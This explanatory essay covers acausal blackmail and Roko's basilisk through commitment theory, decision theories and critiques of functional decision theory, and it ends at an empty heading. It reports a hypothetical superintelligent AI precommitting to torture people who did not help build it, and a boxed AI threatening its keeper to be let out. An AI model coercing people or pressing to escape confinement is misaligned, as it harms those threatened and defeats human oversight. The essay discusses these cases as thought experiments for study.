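# Refusing Blackmail by a Hypothetical Future AI: Commitment, Credibility and Torture

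## What acausal blackmail is and where the idea came from

Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the target predicts what the threatener would do. The two never communicate, and the threatener has no physical influence on the target; they may live centuries apart. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, an argument posted in July 2010 by a user named Roko on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. Roko argued that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had foreseen it and had not done enough to bring it about, and that anyone able to foresee the punishment would already have a reason to help. Most of the blog's users rejected the argument, but it still circulates. It raises an ordinary question in game theory and decision theory about when a threat gives its target a reason to comply.

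### Threats, follow-through and commitment

An ordinary threat combines a demand with a punishment for refusing it. *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes on deterrence, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who goes along with them. A promise can burden its maker when it succeeds, because the reward is then due, while a threat can do so when it fails.

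In the classic analysis, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that some threats merely inform the other side of what the threatener would want to do anyway, such as fight back when attacked. Others concern an act that the threatener would have no incentive to perform, such as ramming a car that will not give way, or calling a costly strike because the employer will not add a few cents to the wage. With threats of this second kind, in Schelling's words, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end." If the employer gives in, the union has spent nothing. If the employer refuses, the members stand to lose more in wages by striking than the few cents were worth, and the refusal has already happened. Follow-through, meaning carrying out the punishment after the target has refused, is then a pure loss unless the union expects other disputes in which a reputation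 for striking will help.

An employer who understands all this can ignore the union. A threat is credible if the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out when the target refuses. If carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener, the threatener has to change something before the threat becomes credible.

Schelling's answer was commitment, a restriction that an agent puts on its own later choices. (Precommitment is a commitment made before the threat.) In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says he won't go above $16,000, the seller knows it is false. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this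 and must choose between $16,000 and no sale. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, lists among the main results of Schelling, who shared that year's prize, that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options.

Slantchev uses a simple game to show how much a state can gain by removing one of its own options. Two states face each other in a crisis, and each may escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers the sensible prediction, each state escalates with a probability of one fifth and can expect −0.2 on average. If the second state visibly destroys its own ability to hold back before the first one moves, the first must choose between −5 and −1. It therefore holds back, and the second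 gets 1 instead of an expected −0.2.

Schelling acknowledged that the device has limits. The seller of the house might find the third party and pay a modest sum to cancel the bet. The seller might also commit first, with a binding refusal to take less than $19,000. If both sides bind themselves before either hears of the other's move, there is no sale. Most importantly, the other side has to know about the commitment. Slantchev illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically but does not tell the Americans about it. Schelling made the same point about kidnappers, who can expect no ransom if they cannot reach the victim's family. In all these cases the threatener must communicate the threat to the target, whereas acausal blackmail is supposed to work without that step.

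### Choosing against an exact copy

How it could do so depends on a dispute about rational choice, which one example is enough to show. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players, unable to communicate, each choose to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version in which an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, neither can affect the other, and both know that they reason in exactly the same way. The payoffs are these:

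| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the past and everything else the act cannot influence. The motive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one. Suppose the agent thinks the copy will cooperate with probability *p*. The agent cannot affect what the copy does in the other room, so *p* is the same whichever act the agent considers. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars on average, and defecting is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the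 agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000 when each could have had a million.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. On this view *p* does not stay fixed, because an agent that learns it has cooperated also learns that its copy has. Cooperating therefore goes with $1,000,000 and defecting with $1,000, so the agent cooperates. The copy need not be perfect. If the two choices match with probability *r*, the expected payoff in dollars is 1,000,000*r* for cooperating and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r* for defecting, so cooperating is better news whenever *r* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely above chance.

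This report calls a third family policy-based decision theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed timeless decision theory, and the cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed functional decision theory, the most recent of the three. Agents who follow these theories choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In the twin case, the agent reasons that the same procedure is running in both rooms, so the twins will either both cooperate or both defect. It cooperates because the first outcome is better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 although neither causes the other to do so.

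Updateless decision theory adds a further step that matters a good deal for blackmail. An updateless agent looks for the best policy, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might observe, rather than the best act in its current situation. It then acts as the policy requires.

Evidential and policy-based reasoners agree about the copy for different reasons, and they disagree in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, as a causal one would, because the lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision. The functional theorist cares about links between a decision and another run or model of the same decision.

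None of these theories has settled the matter. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls causal decision theory the modern academic standard but argues that it is unsatisfactory. Nobody has yet fully formalised updateless decision theory.

Acausal blackmail depends on predictors, which are agents that forecast another agent's choice and act on the forecast. A predictor needs an accurate model of how the other agent decides, but it doesn't have to be a copy of that agent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent facing a good predictor has, in effect, a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. If that is right, the reasoning that leads two copies to cooperate could also apply to two quite different agents who can forecast each other. LessWrong's entry on the subject calls the friendly form acausal trade, in which each agent predicts what the other wants and does it, though the two never communicate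 and one may exist in the other's future. Acausal blackmail replaces the favour with a punishment.

### Roko's argument

LessWrong's reference page on the basilisk sets out the core of the argument with two characters: Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that somebody will run later. The argument has the following premises.

1. Bob will exist at some later time, and Alice is certain of this.
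2. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly, so she can predict what Bob will do.
3. Bob will do things that Alice likes if she has left it a large sum of money, and things that she dislikes if she has not.
4. Because Alice predicts this, the threat already bears on her choice, although Bob does not exist yet and has sent her nothing.

If all four hold, Alice seems to have a reason to leave the money, and Bob profits from a threat it never had to deliver.

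Alice pays before Bob acts, so her payment can affect how Bob treats her in the ordinary causal way, and even a causal decision theorist in her place could see a reason to pay. The strange part is premise 3, because Bob seems to have no reason to punish her. By the time the program runs, Alice has either paid or not, and punishing her uses up resources without changing that. If Bob follows causal decision theory, it will treat its choice as independent of hers and leave her alone. Alice can see this by reading the code, so she keeps her money. The threat fails for the same reason as the union's threat to strike over a few cents.

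A Bob that follows timeless or updateless decision theory might reason otherwise. When Alice models Bob accurately, she has, in effect, a copy of Bob's code in her head. Bob can then treat its decision to punish and Alice's forecast of it as one computation run twice, like the choices of the two prisoners. If the computation outputs "punish those who did not pay", Alice will already have foreseen this and may have paid. In Schelling's example, a bet with a third party binds the buyer, and the seller learns of it. A program that nobody has written yet cannot place a bet. In Roko's argument, its decision theory binds it instead, and Alice learns of the commitment by knowing the code.

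Roko applied this to a kind of AI that Yudkowsky had suggested, a superintelligent system that pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had progressed further morally. Such a system would be benevolent. Roko argued that it would therefore want to exist as early as possible, since people go on dying of things it could have prevented, and that it might accept the suffering of a few if this brought it about sooner. It therefore "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and had not given all their disposable income to reducing these threats to humanity's survival or future. Roko added that the AI would single out people who had thought about this possibility, because they would be better placed to simulate its reasoning. The idea that merely reading the argument is dangerous comes from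 this claim.

Retellings often change whom the AI threatens and what its motives are. In the passage above, Roko's threat falls on people who already knew about existential risk and gave too little, not on everyone who failed to build the machine, and his AI is not malicious. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later post that takes the idea more seriously than most, also describes the original AI as an approximately human-aligned utilitarian that would torture a few people to improve the lives of many.

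Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build an AI with this goal, not as an appeal for money. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* recalls that a commenter in the original thread objected that threats of torture would sooner send a mob with pitchforks to the institute working on such an AI than bring in donations. Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and proposed replacing coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that would leave the AI unable to use negative incentives against people who reduce existential risk. Bensinger traces the confusion to a slip in logic. Someone who says that building a certain AI would lead to torture may be arguing that people should submit to it or that they should not build it, and Roko was arguing the second. According to Bensinger, sites that describe the basilisk as a fundraising device have never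 cited anyone who used it as one.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from LessWrong for about five years. The deletion came within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*, the article on the hostile site RationalWiki. In an angry comment at the time, he told readers to ignore acausal blackmail, and in 2014 he added that a future AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. He also explained that he had never thought Roko's version was correct and had deleted it because he feared some unknown variant might work. The ban backfired. LessWrong's users couldn't discuss the argument on their own site, so RationalWiki became the main source on it for several years, and in 2014 *Slate* ran an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The name "basilisk" comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image harms whoever sees it.

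In most accounts the punishment is torture, which raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a torturer's threats and promises are credible, meaning that the target has good reason to expect torture after refusing and to expect that complying will prevent or end it. Roko's argument depends on this, because the AI wants money and work from people who must believe that giving them will spare them. The second is whether anyone should believe what a victim says under torture, such as a confession, a name or the location of a weapon. Credible threats and promises can make these statements less reliable, because a prisoner who is sure that the pain will continue until he confesses has a strong reason to confess, whether or not he did anything.

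## The case that refusing removes the reason to threaten

Roko's AI would threaten people because it expected some of them to give in. The usual reply is that a sensible person would not give in, and that an AI able to foresee this would have no reason to make the threat. Yudkowsky made this reply in his angry 2010 comment. He saw an obvious equilibrium in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

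He did not claim to have a proof, which he wrote would need a better worked-out version of timeless decision theory. Until then, he wrote, the answer should just be obvious. He also said he would ignore the threat in another thought experiment, where an AI locked in a box threatens to torture simulated copies of its keeper unless it is let out, though he was not sure how to derive this answer. Another comment in the same discussion describes a whiteboard that for a while carried the note "The Singularity Institute does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists", a reference to Yudkowsky's research institute.

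A later version of Yudkowsky's argument compares agents to a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong post, reproduces the argument and disputes it. Nobody threatens a rock, because a rock cannot respond. Any agent can easily do what a rock does, so an agent that fares worse than a rock should behave like one. Yudkowsky illustrates this by adding a third move, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player chooses it, both lose 100. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and one considers the rule "nuke unless the other cooperates, and defect if it does". The rule is worth adopting only against an opponent that would respond to it by cooperating, so a program that can give in to threats attracts them. Being able to respond to offers likewise attracts offers, but these can move both players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.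 On this view, an agent should ignore threats but still respond to offers.

### What a commitment to refuse changes

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) analysed threats with a table in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He listed four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem or be irrational. All four work by making the victim take the punishment more seriously, so none helps against a victim who would refuse even if the punishment were certain.

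Suppose a newly elected mayor has secrets, and a would-be blackmailer knows them. The table below lists the mayor's payoff first and the blackmailer's second.

| | Mayor yields | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | −10, 20 | −100, −1 |
| **No threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The table is based on the assumption that the threatener will expose the mayor if she refuses, even though doing so leaves him 1 worse off. This assumption favors him, since he would normally have to work to make the threat credible. Once he has made it, the mayor yields because she would rather lose 10 than 100, and he threatens her because he foresees this.

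Now suppose that hypnotic suggestions are unbreakable, and that the mayor hires a hypnotist to implant one, on a livestream, never to yield to blackmail. The numbers in the table stay the same, so if she were threatened, she would still lose 100 by refusing, compared with 10 by yielding. But she can no longer yield, so the threatener can no longer get 20. He gets −1 if he threatens her and 0 if he leaves her alone. The commitment helps her only by changing what he expects her to do, which is why she has the session livestreamed.

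The original table has two equilibria. In one, the threatener threatens and the mayor yields. In the other, the mayor is ready to refuse and the threatener leaves her alone, because he would lose 1 by threatening. She loses nothing by being ready to refuse, since no threat comes. Yudkowsky's advice amounts to playing this second, peaceful equilibrium. Game theorists usually discard it in games of this form because it depends on a refusal that the mayor would not want to carry out. If a threat did arrive, refusing would mean giving up 90 to deprive the threatener of 21. Her refusal has the same weakness as the union's threat to strike over a few cents, and the hypnotist removes that weakness as Schelling's bet did for the buyer of the house.

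If the threatener thinks that the mayor will yield with probability *y*, his expected gain from a threat is 20*y* − (1 − *y*), or 21*y* − 1. This is positive whenever *y* exceeds 1/21, a little under 5 percent, so he still expects to gain slightly by threatening a mayor who seems 95 percent certain to refuse. More generally, if the threatener gains *g* when the target yields and loses *k* by punishing a refusal, a threat is worth making when *y* exceeds *k*/(*g* + *k*).

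Threateners are therefore much easier to deter when carrying out the punishment would use up a lot of their resources. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats could lead to large-scale suffering, gives the example of someone who demands $1,000 for not pressing a button that would destroy $10,000 of another person's money and cost her $500. Her threat is worthwhile only if the chance that her target will pay is better than one in three. But torturing a few people might take a superintelligent system like Roko's AI almost no resources. The chance of compliance it needed would then be close to zero, and only a refusal that it regarded as practically certain would deter it.

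### Punishing oneself for yielding

Unbreakable hypnosis does not exist. A mayor who merely adopts a policy of refusing could drop it when the threat arrives, and a threatener who foresees this will threaten her. In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) proposed a solution in which the target changes its own payoffs. He imagines an agent that can lower its payoff for any outcome but cannot raise any payoff. For example, it might build a robot that will give it a painful shock if it ever pays a blackmailer.

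In the mayor's case, the shock has to be worse than a loss of 90. Suppose it is as bad as a loss of 95. Yielding to a threat now leaves her 105 worse off in total, while refusing still leaves her 100 worse off, so she refuses, as even a causal decision theorist would in her position. The threatener can work this out and leaves her alone, so the robot never has to shock anybody.

Pruss also explains why the threatened person would not undo the arrangement if a threat did arrive. She would like to raise her payoff for yielding back to −10, but she cannot. She could get herself to yield by lowering her payoff for refusing to, say, −110. But she would then lose 105 instead of the 100 she would have lost by refusing, so she has no reason to do it.

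In Pruss's simple model of promises and other commitments, breaking a commitment makes an outcome worse for the person who made the commitment, while keeping it adds nothing. If keeping a commitment brought a bonus, he points out, people would have reason to promise to do things they were going to do anyway, such as eat breakfast.

The proposal explains refusal without any exotic decision theory, and Schelling's buyer uses the same device. But the device becomes hard to apply as the threatened punishment grows. The penalty for yielding has to exceed the difference in badness between the punishment and the demand, so someone resisting a threat of extreme torture would need to arrange something almost as bad for herself. She could also usually find a way to switch off any robot she had built to impose the penalty.

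### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Those who favour policy-based decision theories think that an ideally rational agent does not need a hypnotist or a robot. *The Blackmail Equation*, a write-up of a model Yudkowsky presented at a 2010 workshop, illustrates why. A baron has had an affair with a countess and could reveal it, which would leave each of them 100 worse off. She can pay him 10 to keep quiet. The baron has four possible tactics. For each, he works out what the countess would do if she took it as settled, then picks the tactic that leaves him best off. The table gives the results, with her payoff first. The last column shows the results for a countess who never pays.

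| Baron's tactic | Countess who takes it as settled | Countess who never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Keep silent in any case | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Reveal in any case | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Reveal only if she does not pay | −10, 10 | −100, −100 |

The two columns differ only in the last row, which is blackmail. The baron chooses it against the countess who adapts to his tactic, but does best by keeping quiet if the countess never pays. Yudkowsky commented under the post that he had meant only that a baron can blackmail a countess designed in a particular way. Another countess could decide not to pay, "unconditional on anything the Baron does". He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats".

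The model does not explain how a rational countess would come to be of the second sort. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, addresses this question with a case in which an AI researcher considers blackmailing a program that has grown rich by trading on the stock market. He has obtained the program's source code and can use it to predict perfectly what the program will do. He has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both him and the program at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the program can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the program will pay.

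Suppose the program follows causal decision theory. If it finds the virus in place, it loses $100 million by paying or at least $150 million by refusing, so it pays. The researcher reads this in the code, releases the virus and collects the money. A program that would refuse keeps all its money, because the researcher would never release the virus against it.

By contrast, an agent that chooses policies compares "pay if the virus appears" with "refuse if the virus appears" before taking into account which situation it is in. The first policy brings the virus and a loss of $100 million, and the second brings neither. The agent therefore chooses to refuse, and it does so even if it is looking at the virus. Soares and Fallenstein grant that it is odd for an agent to set aside what it has seen. They suggest that it acts as though it could not tell whether it was seeing a real virus or was only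 part of the researcher's prediction of what it would do on seeing one. If it is part of the prediction, its refusal stops the researcher.

They also point out that a causal decision theorist designing a program for these conditions would design one that refuses. A causal program that knew someone was about to steal its code would pay for a way to bind itself to refuse. It gives in only because it decides again once the virus is there.

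A variant called retro blackmail shows that choosing policies is still not enough by itself. The researcher has a copy of the program's original code, and the program can rewrite itself after the theft but before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal program reasons that he is studying the old copy, which it can no longer change. If the copy shows a program that pays, he will release the virus anyway, and a program rewritten to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A causal program that was certain of this would even give up $49 million to keep the ability to pay. A program that regarded itself and the copy as running one computation would conclude that if it rewrites itself to refuse, the researcher will predict this and never release the virus. The case for refusal therefore also depends on treating a prediction as varying with the decision, the part of updateless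 decision theory that Soares and Fallenstein could not fully formalise.

### Why evidential decision theorists are said to pay

Evidential decision theory does connect predictions with decisions, yet an evidential decision theorist facing the virus would pay too. With the virus already there, refusing is worse news than paying. A further case, XOR blackmail, has an evidential decision theorist paying where a causal one refuses. (XOR is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

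In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this and asks for the $1,000.

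An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, the house must be sound, and if she refuses, it must have termites. She would much rather learn that she had lost $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying has no effect on the termites, and whether she is the kind of person who pays determines only when the letter comes. If the chance of termites is *p*, someone who would refuse loses 1,000,000*p* dollars on average, and someone who would pay loses a further 1,000(1 − *p*). Knowing herself well does not help, because she pays even if she is already sure that she will.

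The losses are larger in the original version by Soares and Fallenstein. In that version, an investment program assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender asks for $100 million. On average, a program that pays loses $100.2 million and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explains such differences by how much of the world an agent imagines changing along with its act. An evidential reasoner changes everything correlated with the act, including the termites in this case, while a causal reasoner changes the least. A functional decision theorist falls in between. She refuses to pay, as a causal decision theorist does, but she thinks the predictor would have sent the letter under different conditions if she had been someone who pays.

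XOR blackmail is unusual because the sender never threatens harm. It counts against evidential decision theory as a guide to dealing with predictors, but it provides little evidence about whether refusing deters threats.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

The blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss most fully does contain a threat. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it. It stops only if the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. He can predict her perfectly, and he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. She then receives a letter saying that it is running.

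Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, since the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows how they reason, so he can safely target them. Either would have paid in advance for a way to bind herself to refuse.

A functional decision theorist who got such a letter would reason in these steps:

1. What she does about the letter is the output of her decision procedure, and the blackmailer ran an accurate model of that procedure before he acted.
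2. If the output is "pay", he foresaw it and started the program, and she loses $1,000.
3. If the output is "refuse", he foresaw that as well and never started the program, and she loses nothing.
4. She prefers to lose nothing, so she refuses.

The third step looks absurd for someone who has the letter in front of her, because she seems to be ignoring what she can see. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the letter does affect her choice, because she learns from it that she has to settle the part of her policy that covers receiving a letter. She still has to allow that she might have seen something different if her policy were different. If the blackmailer is infallible, no one who reasons this way ever gets a letter.

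The strangeness is harder to dismiss when the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose that 0.09 percent of the time, he wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Someone whose policy is to pay always gets a letter and loses $1,000, while a refuser gets one 0.09 percent of the time and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of $900. A functional decision theorist refuses even after a letter arrives, when she knows that the blackmailer was wrong and that refusing will cost her a million dollars. Critics make this kind of objection with a thought experiment called Bomb, in which functional decision theory recommends an act that the agent knows will kill her.

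If the error rate rises to 0.11 percent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011 percent, but refusing would then cost only $110, so this must be a mistake.) Their theory therefore only partly supports Yudkowsky's 2010 advice to ignore all acausal blackmail, because a functional decision theorist ignores it only if the blackmailer seldom threatens people who would refuse.

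### How accurate the predictor has to be

The same reasoning gives a threshold for the mayor. Suppose the threatener makes a threat only when he predicts she will yield, and his prediction is right with probability *q* whatever her policy. If her policy is to yield, he threatens her with probability *q* and each threat loses her 10, so her average loss is 10*q*. If her policy is to refuse, he threatens her only by mistake, with probability 1 − *q*, and each threat loses her 100, so her average loss is 100(1 − *q*). Refusing is the better policy when 100(1 − *q*) is less than 10*q*, that is, when *q* exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent.

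If the target would lose *L* from the punishment and *c* from meeting the demand, refusing is better when the blackmailer's accuracy, *q*, exceeds *L*/(*L* + *c*). The trading program would lose $150 million if punished and $100 million if it paid, so it should refuse any blackmailer who is right more than 60 percent of the time. For a given punishment, a larger demand lowers this threshold because yielding saves less.

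This calculation assumes that a threatener will want to threaten anyone he predicts will yield, but whether he does depends on how many other targets would yield. Suppose only one of 201 mayors would yield, and the threatener's predictions are right 10 times in 11. He has a 10/11 chance of picking out the one who would yield, and he will wrongly pick out about 18 of the 200 who would refuse. If he threatens everyone he picks out, he gains about 18 on average and loses about 18, so he breaks even. If more than one mayor in 201 would yield, he profits by making threats. Each refusing mayor is still better off than if she were someone who would yield, but a few people who would yield are enough to make threats profitable, and some of those who refuse will suffer because of his mistakes.

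Torture makes the requirement far more demanding. The next table keeps the cost of yielding at 10 and raises the cost of the punishment.

| Cost of the punishment | Refusing is better if the predictor is right more than | Errors must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9% of the time | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 1 in 101 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,001 |

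As the punishment grows without limit, the required accuracy approaches 1. If someone considers a torture infinitely bad, no fallible predictor is accurate enough, and by this calculation she should yield to any threatener who might make a mistake about her. In Roko's case, the threat would be a policy of torturing those who did not help, and the AI would make a mistake if it adopted that policy in the false belief that a particular person, perhaps long dead by then, would have given in. The worse the torture Roko's readers imagine, the more the case for refusal depends on the AI almost never making that mistake.

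### Threateners who ignore the prediction

Overall accuracy is a slightly misleading measure, because the target's choice should depend on how much her policy changes her chance of being threatened. Suppose the probability of being threatened is *h* for people who would yield and *f* for people who would refuse. The target then loses *ch* on average by yielding and *Lf* by refusing, so refusing is better when *f*/*h* is below *c*/*L*. For the mayor, refusing has to make a threat less than a tenth as likely. In the case of the incriminating program, where a person who would pay always gets a letter, refusing has to cut the chance of getting one to less than one in a thousand.

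Some threateners may pay no attention to what the target would do. They threaten everyone and punish everyone who refuses. For them *f* and *h* are equal, so refusing is worse than giving in whenever the punishment is worse than the demand. This is true however well they can predict the mayor.

A threatener might have a reason to carry out his threats even against victims who will never give in. The post that disputes Yudkowsky's argument about the rock describes a threatener who is happy to nuke the occasional rock to show his other victims that turning into a rock will not protect them. He loses something each time, but he gets it back from the people who keep surrendering. A crime boss could also become such a threatener by hiring the mayor's hypnotist. Yudkowsky had made an exception for agents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions, but a threatener who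 punishes every refusal, whatever the reasoning, does not clearly fall under it.

For a similar reason, functional decision theorists can't easily dismiss the case as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does better than its rivals in "fair" problems, those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the dilemma she faces. They admit that any theory will do badly against someone who punishes people for holding it. But a threatener who punishes all refusals is responding to what people do, so the problem seems fair by their definition. If the mayor can't affect whether the threatener threatens her, a functional decision theorist in her place would yield and lose 10, while the mayor who has been to the hypnotist would lose 100.

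## The objection that refusal must be bound in advance, and whether people can do that

Causal decision theorists agree that the mayor does well to have the hypnotist make sure she will refuse, if threateners leave alone anyone who is sure to refuse. But they deny that refusing is rational once a threat has arrived and she is still free to choose. By then her choice cannot affect whether she is threatened, and she can only lose 10 by giving in or 100 by refusing. On this view, it can be rational to bind oneself in advance to an act that it would be irrational to choose when the time comes.

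### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* in 2018. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he wanted to explain why he thought their theory was wrong. He imagines a woman who would be ruined if her indiscretion came out, and a blackmailer who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but he occasionally makes a mistake and blackmails someone who would refuse. The woman is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again, so refusing would not deter anyone else.

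Schwarz thinks someone who has already been blackmailed would be insane not to pay. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because blackmailers seldom bother people who refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once she faces the demand, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

A commenter pointed out that a functional decision theorist would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, the thresholds in the previous section imply that refusing is the better policy only if it makes blackmail less than one hundred-thousandth as likely. No human blackmailer reads people that well. Schwarz accepted the point but replied that, under the theory, one should still refuse if the predictor is good enough, and he objects to that advice.

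Schwarz also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow their theory do better, but whether they do depends on whom one compares. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 from everyone who would pay and, by mistake, from one in a million of those who would refuse, and that anyone who refuses a demand loses $100,000. Among a million people of each kind, the payers lose $1,000,000 in total and the refusers lose $100,000, so the refusers do ten times better as a group. But one refuser bears that whole loss, and she does far worse than anyone else who received a demand. Schwarz thinks a decision theory should give good results across many kinds of problem, "no matter how these problems came about", which favours the payers. He adds that he cannot prove this is the right test.

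Some defenders of the theory question whether the woman is really in the predicament she seems to be in. A LessWrong user called dxu, whom a reader quoted under Schwarz's review, argued that the person facing the demand might be either the real target or a hypothetical one in the blackmailer's forecast, and that her decision settles which. She is almost certainly real if she pays and very likely hypothetical if she refuses. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Dxu's argument has some force if the blackmailer predicts people by running simulations detailed enough to have experiences like hers. But if he relies on her letters and bank statements, he simulates no one, so she cannot be a simulation.

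### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a higher-stakes case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if the agent takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box it would take. She would have kept the left box empty if the simulation had chosen it, but the simulation chose the right box, so she put a bomb in the left one and wrote a note explaining this. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

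Functional decision theory recommends the left box. If the agent's decision procedure outputs "left", it did so in the simulation too, so the predictor put no bomb there and the agent saves $100. But an agent who sees the bomb in the left box and follows this advice burns to death. MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one with the best result. Bomb works like blackmail by an almost infallible predictor, with the $100 as the demand and the fire as the punishment, although it contains no threat.

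The researcher Abram Demski replied under MacAskill's critique that updateless decision theory ranks policies by how well an agent can expect to do before it learns what is in the boxes. By that measure, taking the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, while taking the right box costs $100 for certain. The left box is better for any agent that considers its death less bad than losing $100 trillion trillion. Demski also argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should give some account of how agents come to face it. Nearly every agent disposed to take the left box finds it empty, and MacAskill's story is about one of the rare agents that does not.

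MacAskill could accept all of this. Demski has explained why it is good to be the kind of agent that takes the left box, but the dispute is about whether this settles what to do after seeing the bomb. Another commenter, who knew updateless decision theory well, conceded that some version of the argument succeeds against applying the theory to humans. The theory makes an agent care about its copies as much as itself, which most people do not.

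MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory's advice depends on how the predictor works, an objection that bears more directly on a future AI. The theory's defenders usually assume, as *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) does, that the predictor and the target depend on the same function. But a predictor might use a much cruder method. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, and the predictor just finds out where people come from. Functional decision theory would then presumably treat the link between choice and prediction as only a correlation and give the same advice as causal decision theory, which in a blackmail case is to give in. An AI predicting how people from an earlier century would have chosen would have to work from surviving records. Nobody has a precise account of how good its reconstruction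 of a person must be for the reconstruction and the person to count as running the same procedure.

MacAskill prefers to judge acts and characters separately, each by its causal consequences. Giving in to the blackmailer can then be the right act, even though it is right to be the sort of person who refuses. He sees no contradiction in calling the refusal irrational and the disposition that produces it rational, because they are different things.

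### A drug that makes torture useless

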